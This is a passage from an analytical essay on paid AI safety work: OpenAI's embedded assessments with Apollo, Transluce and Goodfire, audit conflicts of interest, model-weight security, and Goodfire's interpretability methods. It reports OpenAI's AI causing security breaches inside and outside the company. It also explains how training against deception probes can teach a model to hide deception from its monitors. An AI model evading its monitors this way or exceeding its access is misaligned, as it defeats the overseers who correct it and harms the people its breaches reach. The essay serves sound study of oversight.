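OpenAI's protocols cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", a term that usually means a wait before an assessor may take certain jobs. OpenAI also approves individual Transluce staff and can screen them for conflicts. This check has good security reasons, but it lets the company being assessed help decide who is independent enough to assess it.

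### Who limits the access

Transluce said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Critics described similar limits across the whole programme. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out what an outsider has not thought to ask. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

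OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz thought the partners were credible and the work was valuable. He was glad the programme was voluntary, but thought it fell short of Altman's promise.

On 4 December Apollo's own head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale feared that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, but it accepted them.

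These limits seem to come from OpenAI's control over access rather than from Apollo being a company. Transluce, a non-profit that is taking no fee, agreed not to publish anything about internal-only models, although internal use is a large part of the reason for embedding evaluators. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which has authority over OpenAI, will receive Transluce's findings without redactions, but the public will see less.

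Apollo's public criticism is also limited evidence against the fear that a company will keep quiet to protect a customer. OpenAI chose all the participants and gave them different questions, so nobody can separate the effect of legal form from the effect of the assignment. Complaining about access is also easier than publishing a damaging finding about a model that a possible customer is about to sell. Apollo's two reports will be a much better test.

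Some restrictions have a reasonable purpose, since every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection left exposed by mistake. METR believes that no sensitive information was lost, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. These incidents support OpenAI's decision to make assessors work on its premises with its equipment, but they are a weaker reason for limiting which OpenAI employees the assessors may talk to there.

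### When the audited company pays

In commercial auditing, a company chooses and pays its auditor, and can switch to another the next year. The people who rely on the report, such as lenders or the public, usually don't pay for it. An auditor who reports problems therefore risks losing the client, while one who is too lenient may suffer only if the failure later becomes public. An evaluation company has only a few frontier developers to serve, so it could lose a large part of its income by offending one of them.

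A developer has mixed incentives when it hires an outside assessor. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that outside tests should protect against blind spots and foster trust in the company's evaluations and safeguards. An assessor who always approves won't earn that trust, so a developer that wants it has some reason to hire an independent one. But the developer would still prefer a favorable report, and it can influence the result without asking anyone to lie, by choosing which question the assessor answers.

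For the same reason, refusing payment solves only part of the problem. A non-profit evaluator that doesn't need OpenAI's money still needs access to its models, and may soften its criticism to be invited back. Two months before the pilots, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles to guide outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay makes sense when a finding would help attackers, but OpenAI set these terms for its own assessment.

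Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's stated safety claims and report the result publicly. It draws on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. If the claims are public, readers can at least see when a developer has let an assessor check only the easy ones. A stronger remedy would be for a regulator to assign the evaluators and pay them from a charge on all developers, so that evaluators wouldn't lose business by writing a harsh report. Under the November programme, OpenAI still selected the assessors, negotiated their terms and granted their access. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord.

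Ho was right that an evaluation business would have to compete with free non-profits. Transluce does work for free that a company might hope to sell. Outside assessments have also had public influence. NPR reported that an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development had led to calls for new regulation. Apollo still became a company, but competition from non-profits may help explain why it sells monitoring software. It is easier to charge customers for daily monitoring of their own agents than for evaluations they can get from a non-profit.

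How government audits affect private evaluators depends on how the law is written. If state inspectors do the testing themselves, they take work away from private evaluators, as Ho feared. If the law instead requires developers to hire an outside auditor, it creates customers who would not otherwise have paid, but the auditor has a conflict of interest unless someone other than the developer chooses it.

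### Protecting model weights

Security should be easier to sell, because a developer's model weights are extremely valuable. Thieves might steal them by exploiting software flaws, bribing or deceiving an employee who has access, or tampering with the machines. Suppliers can sell defences such as access controls, which reduce the number of people and programs that can read the weights, and simulated attacks, which test whether those controls work.

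Isolated hardware addresses a different problem, which is that the weights often run on somebody else's computers. In a paper on the subject, Anthropic distinguishes the model's owner, the owner of the data that users put in, and the computing provider, who may be three separate parties. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip that even the machine's operator cannot look into. The weights are readable only inside it, and the chip produces cryptographic proof of which program is running there, so the model's owner can check that the program will not copy the weights out. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cautions that users must still trust the hardware manufacturer and some network operators, among others.

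Irregular, an Israeli company formerly called Pattern Labs, says in *Introducing Frontier AI Security* that its platform runs controlled simulations to test how useful frontier models would be to an attacker and how well they withstand attacks. OpenAI has cited Irregular's evaluations in the safety documentation for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and Google DeepMind researchers have used the platform in a paper on AI cyberattacks. Irregular also wrote a white paper with Anthropic on isolated hardware. According to Irregular, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote a report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research institute.

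SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab* reports the company's claim to have millions of dollars in annual revenue. This is the best evidence here for Ho's side of the disagreement, because Irregular tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has income and attracts investors. But a citation does not show who paid for the work, and revenue in the millions is small compared with the $80 million raised, so investors are paying for the market they expect to develop.

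Irregular's work differs a good deal from the security agent that Ho imagined on the devices of ordinary companies and families, and is closer to his red-teaming idea. Such an agent might stop a criminal from tricking an AI developer's employee into giving up a password, but it would do little against an employee who copies the model weights on purpose or someone who reaches the servers by another route.

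Developers may not be buying enough protection. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report of 4 December that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. Level 3 should keep out criminal gangs, but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. Yet Anthropic wrote in its own August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer met that standard.

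Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the laboratories say about the risk and what they spend on cybersecurity, and thinks they should be required to do more. Cost may partly explain the mismatch. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the same reviews, warns that tighter security could be very costly for the companies. Also, when a model is stolen, its developer loses a commercial advantage, but anyone the thief attacks with it bears the rest of the harm, so even a well-informed developer may buy less security than the public needs.

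## Whether selling interpretability makes AI safer: Ho's company Goodfire

In 2023, before Ho published his list, another would-be founder had spent three months trying to sell mechanistic interpretability as a service, and described the attempt in a comment on the LessWrong post *Why Is No One Trying To Align Profit Incentives With Alignment Research?* A venture firm and the startup programme Y Combinator both replied that the ideas were not far enough along, and the commenter mostly agreed. Working out how a one-layer network sorted its inputs into two classes had taken 24 days of concentrated work. A one-layer language model was proving harder, and commercial models have dozens of layers.

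The commenter had not found the right customer either. Someone who gets a bad answer from a language model can often run it again, so an explanation of the error is nice to have but not essential. The commenter thought the ideal customer might not exist "until AI models do something really bad". Ho had also listed the idea as perhaps out of reach for now, and worried that interpretability might help capabilities more than safety.

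Other founders were less cautious. *Introducing Leap Labs, an AI interpretability startup*, also from 2023, promised that the company would eventually put a safety-focused interpretability system into every leading AI laboratory's pipeline.

### $207 million in eighteen months

Ho had much less trouble raising money. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced on 15 August 2024 that Lightspeed Venture Partners had led the company's first round. Ho's co-founders were Tom McGrath, who had started DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and Dan Balsam, the founding engineer at RippleMatch. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* describes the next round, which Menlo Ventures led in April 2025. Anthropic also invested, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks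 understandable and steerable. On 5 February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a $150 million round led by B Capital at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The other investors included Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive.

The total is more than six times the FTX Future Fund's grants to AI safety. Ho was therefore right that investors would finance this kind of research on a larger scale than donors had. But none of the three announcements gives a revenue figure. The valuation reflects what investors think Goodfire may earn, and they could be right about that even if its tools never prevent a serious accident.

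### What Goodfire sells

In 2023 Ho leaned towards open-source software with paid support. Goodfire released some free interpretability tools in January 2025, for two of Meta's Llama models, but its business developed differently. It first built a platform called Ember, which gave customers access to their models' internals. By 2026 it was offering a "model design environment" that its researchers and customers use together. Goodfire said it was taking on only "a few select design partners". Customers presumably pay for the researchers' time as well as the software, which makes the business harder to expand than the one Ho sketched.

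Much of the work is in biology. Goodfire identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by studying the internals of a model of epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect how genes behave) built by the company Prima Mente. It also works with the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. In 2024 Deng described Goodfire as a company that helped developers debug models and aimed to "mitigate catastrophic risks". Two years later, scientific discovery was one of its platform's two main uses. This work is useful and may pay for safety research, but it also widens the company's focus in the sort of way Hobbhahn warned founders about.

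### How the tools work

As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that later layers use. Researchers look for patterns in these activations that correlate with a behaviour. One tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from examples where researchers already know whether the model was, say, making up a fact. The probe can then flag made-up facts in new text. Another tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. A person or another AI model labels each feature from the text that activates it.

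Once researchers have found the relevant features, they can strengthen or weaken them while the model runs. Goodfire's larger ambition is to control what a model learns. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath gives the example of a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on it makes the model better at arithmetic but also more inclined to talk that way.

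Training adjusts a model along the gradient, the direction of change that would make the desired text more likely. At each token (a word or piece of a word), McGrath multiplies a feature's activation by the inner product of the feature's direction and the gradient, which measures how closely the two align. McGrath then averages these products over the text to give each feature a score. The scores show roughly what the model is about to learn, which in this case included encouraging language and a habit of starting phrases with "So".

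A trainer would like the model to learn the arithmetic but not the pirate talk. Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient does not work for long, because training on the text still rewards pirate talk and the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire looks for methods that do not work against the training process in this way. It names one such method, preventative steering, as an inspiration. Trainers artificially add the unwanted trait during training, so that training puts little pressure on the model to learn it, and stop adding it afterwards.

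### Tracing a fault to the training data

The clearest example of a safety use comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes almost everything about how it builds its Olmo models. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Olmo 3 to study preference training, in which a model learns from prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected response. Ai2's dataset has hundreds of thousands of these examples, too many for anyone to check by reading.

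Before doing a full training run, Goodfire predicted from the data which behaviours the training would strengthen or suppress. It then studied a known fault in Olmo. Preference training had improved the model's general abilities, but refusal tests showed that the model had also become more willing to help with harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this change to individual examples in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. The researchers then altered the data and measured whether this reduced the fault and preserved the general improvement.

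They could do this because Ai2 also publishes its recipes and saved versions of the model from different stages of training. The researchers could change one component and compare the result with the official version, which gives much better evidence of a cause than a correlation in the finished model.

The method also found that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Nobody had been looking for this behaviour. It is harmless, but a dangerous one could be just as unexpected, and ordinary evaluations catch only the behaviours somebody thought to test.

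The case also bears on the dispute over capabilities. A developer that finds new training has weakened a safeguard might otherwise have to discard that training. Goodfire's method is meant to let the developer restore the safeguard and keep the improvement from the training. That makes the model safer, but it also makes a more capable model easier to release. Because Ai2 gives its materials away, the project doesn't show whether developers will pay. Frontier developers keep their training data secret, so Goodfire would have to work inside those companies to do the same work on their models.

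### How much of a model anyone can read

All of this depends on how well researchers understand what they find inside a model. In autumn 2026 Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been far too pessimistic, and that researchers can mostly study a network's neurons (its basic units) directly. Researchers had long thought that many neurons did several unrelated jobs. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If that is right, researchers must first untangle the network with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder.

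Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, had been easy to interpret. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, and found that 99% to 100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each direction is called a "pole". In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggested that about 90% of neuron poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though it studied a different model with weaker tools.

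Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to do several jobs started with one and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". But what counts as one job is partly a judgement, and Cammarata says the percentages depend on where researchers set the threshold.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by the LessWrong user testingthewaters, summarises further measurements that Goodfire later published. In models that use only some of their parts for each token, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the prediction error by just 2.9%. A researcher may therefore need to examine only a few neurons to explain most of what a model does with a text. However, an average over ordinary text reveals little about rare behaviour, which matters most for catastrophic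 risk. testingthewaters made a similar point and wanted to see the methods tried on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns the model had never seen. testingthewaters also suggested checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

Better-known researchers were also unconvinced, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay misleads the public about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

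Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are less contradictory than they look, because someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce a plan or a lie. Safety depends mostly on the combinations. Cammarata accepts that nobody yet knows how much the combinations matter, and that some readers have taken the claims too far. If the essay is right, Goodfire's work faces one less obstacle, but the essay does not show that anyone can read a model's intentions.

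### Training on the warning signal

The sharpest criticism of Goodfire concerns intentional design, its name for using interpretability to shape training. If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may stop deceiving, or it may learn to represent deception in a way the probe misses. In the second case, the model is still deceptive but looks honest, and the developer can no longer use the probe to find out. Some safety researchers call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

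Goodfire accepts that naive versions fail like this, and offers its work on hallucinations (invented facts) as a counterexample. In that work, a probe supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, but it ran on a frozen copy of the original model instead of the one in training. The model in training could therefore change its score only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own internals. Goodfire says this cut hallucinations by half and kept working over billions of tokens of training. The probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model, which surprised the researchers.

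This answers the claim that such training always spoils the probe, but it is much weaker evidence about scheming. Researchers can check an invented fact against the world to find out whether the probe still works, whereas they may have no independent way to check for a hidden goal.

A broader objection, which McGrath calls "a real tension", is that interpretability can't serve as an independent test of models if developers also train on it. Amodei has proposed keeping it as a test for models trained by other means. McGrath suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. That works only if training against the first set leaves the second unaffected, which researchers would have to establish for each pair of techniques.

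Critics were not unanimous. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends the research, which FAR and fellows at Anthropic have also pursued, as a normal part of the field. Its author does not know whether using such methods on frontier models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a clear mistake not to find out. This is a good argument for doing the experiments, but it is less clear that a company whose investors expect a return should judge when the results are good enough.

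One critic pressed McGrath on that point in an online exchange, and could not see how Goodfire would justify its valuation without helping to train frontier models. McGrath replied that the leading developers would make terrible customers because there are very few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and they could easily copy the methods and cut Goodfire out. McGrath would support training on internals in a frontier run only after finding a strong solution to the testing problem, and promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence. But McGrath declined to rule out frontier developers as customers, since Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, and a good safety method is worthless if nobody uses it on the models that matter. The critic predicted that a frontier developer would more likely buy the company.

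The critic also distrusted Goodfire because it had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of which were secret. McGrath called the criticism fair and said the company's standard paperwork no longer included such agreements.

Goodfire's own essay gives some support to the critics' concern about capabilities. In it, the company promises that models will learn more from each example and from feedback in plain language, which would help any developer build a better model, whether or not that developer cared about safety. McGrath acknowledged in the exchange that some techniques Goodfire might sell could raise capabilities, but expected the effect to be small and bounded.

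### OpenAI's offer and Goodfire's work there

The commenter's 2023 prediction that a customer would appear only after AI had done something really bad nearly came true. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during this period. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

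OpenAI's offer was at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. That could mean more valuable to the world as an independent company, or worth more money later. Either way, Goodfire can still work with other developers, which it might not have been able to do as a department of OpenAI.

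In November Goodfire joined OpenAI's programme of embedded assessments. Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor, debug and align training runs. OpenAI says its own researchers are the primary audience for the findings and will use them to improve safety, while Goodfire publishes some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help.

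The description fits, because Apollo has specific claims to test and will report its conclusions to the public, while Goodfire's job is mainly to help the developer improve its models. Outsiders should not treat Goodfire's involvement as independent evidence that those models are safe. Its commercial ties would also be awkward for an assessor, because Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, is one of its investors, and OpenAI itself recently wanted to buy it.

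Contract work could still reduce risk more directly than a public report. If Goodfire finds halfway through a training run that a model is learning to deceive its supervisors, OpenAI can stop the run or change the data before anyone uses the model. But the testing problem arises here even if no probe supplies a reward. If OpenAI's researchers keep adjusting the training until Goodfire's tools stop finding problems, they may select a model whose faults the tools can't detect. They would need to check the result with a method they hadn't used to guide those adjustments.
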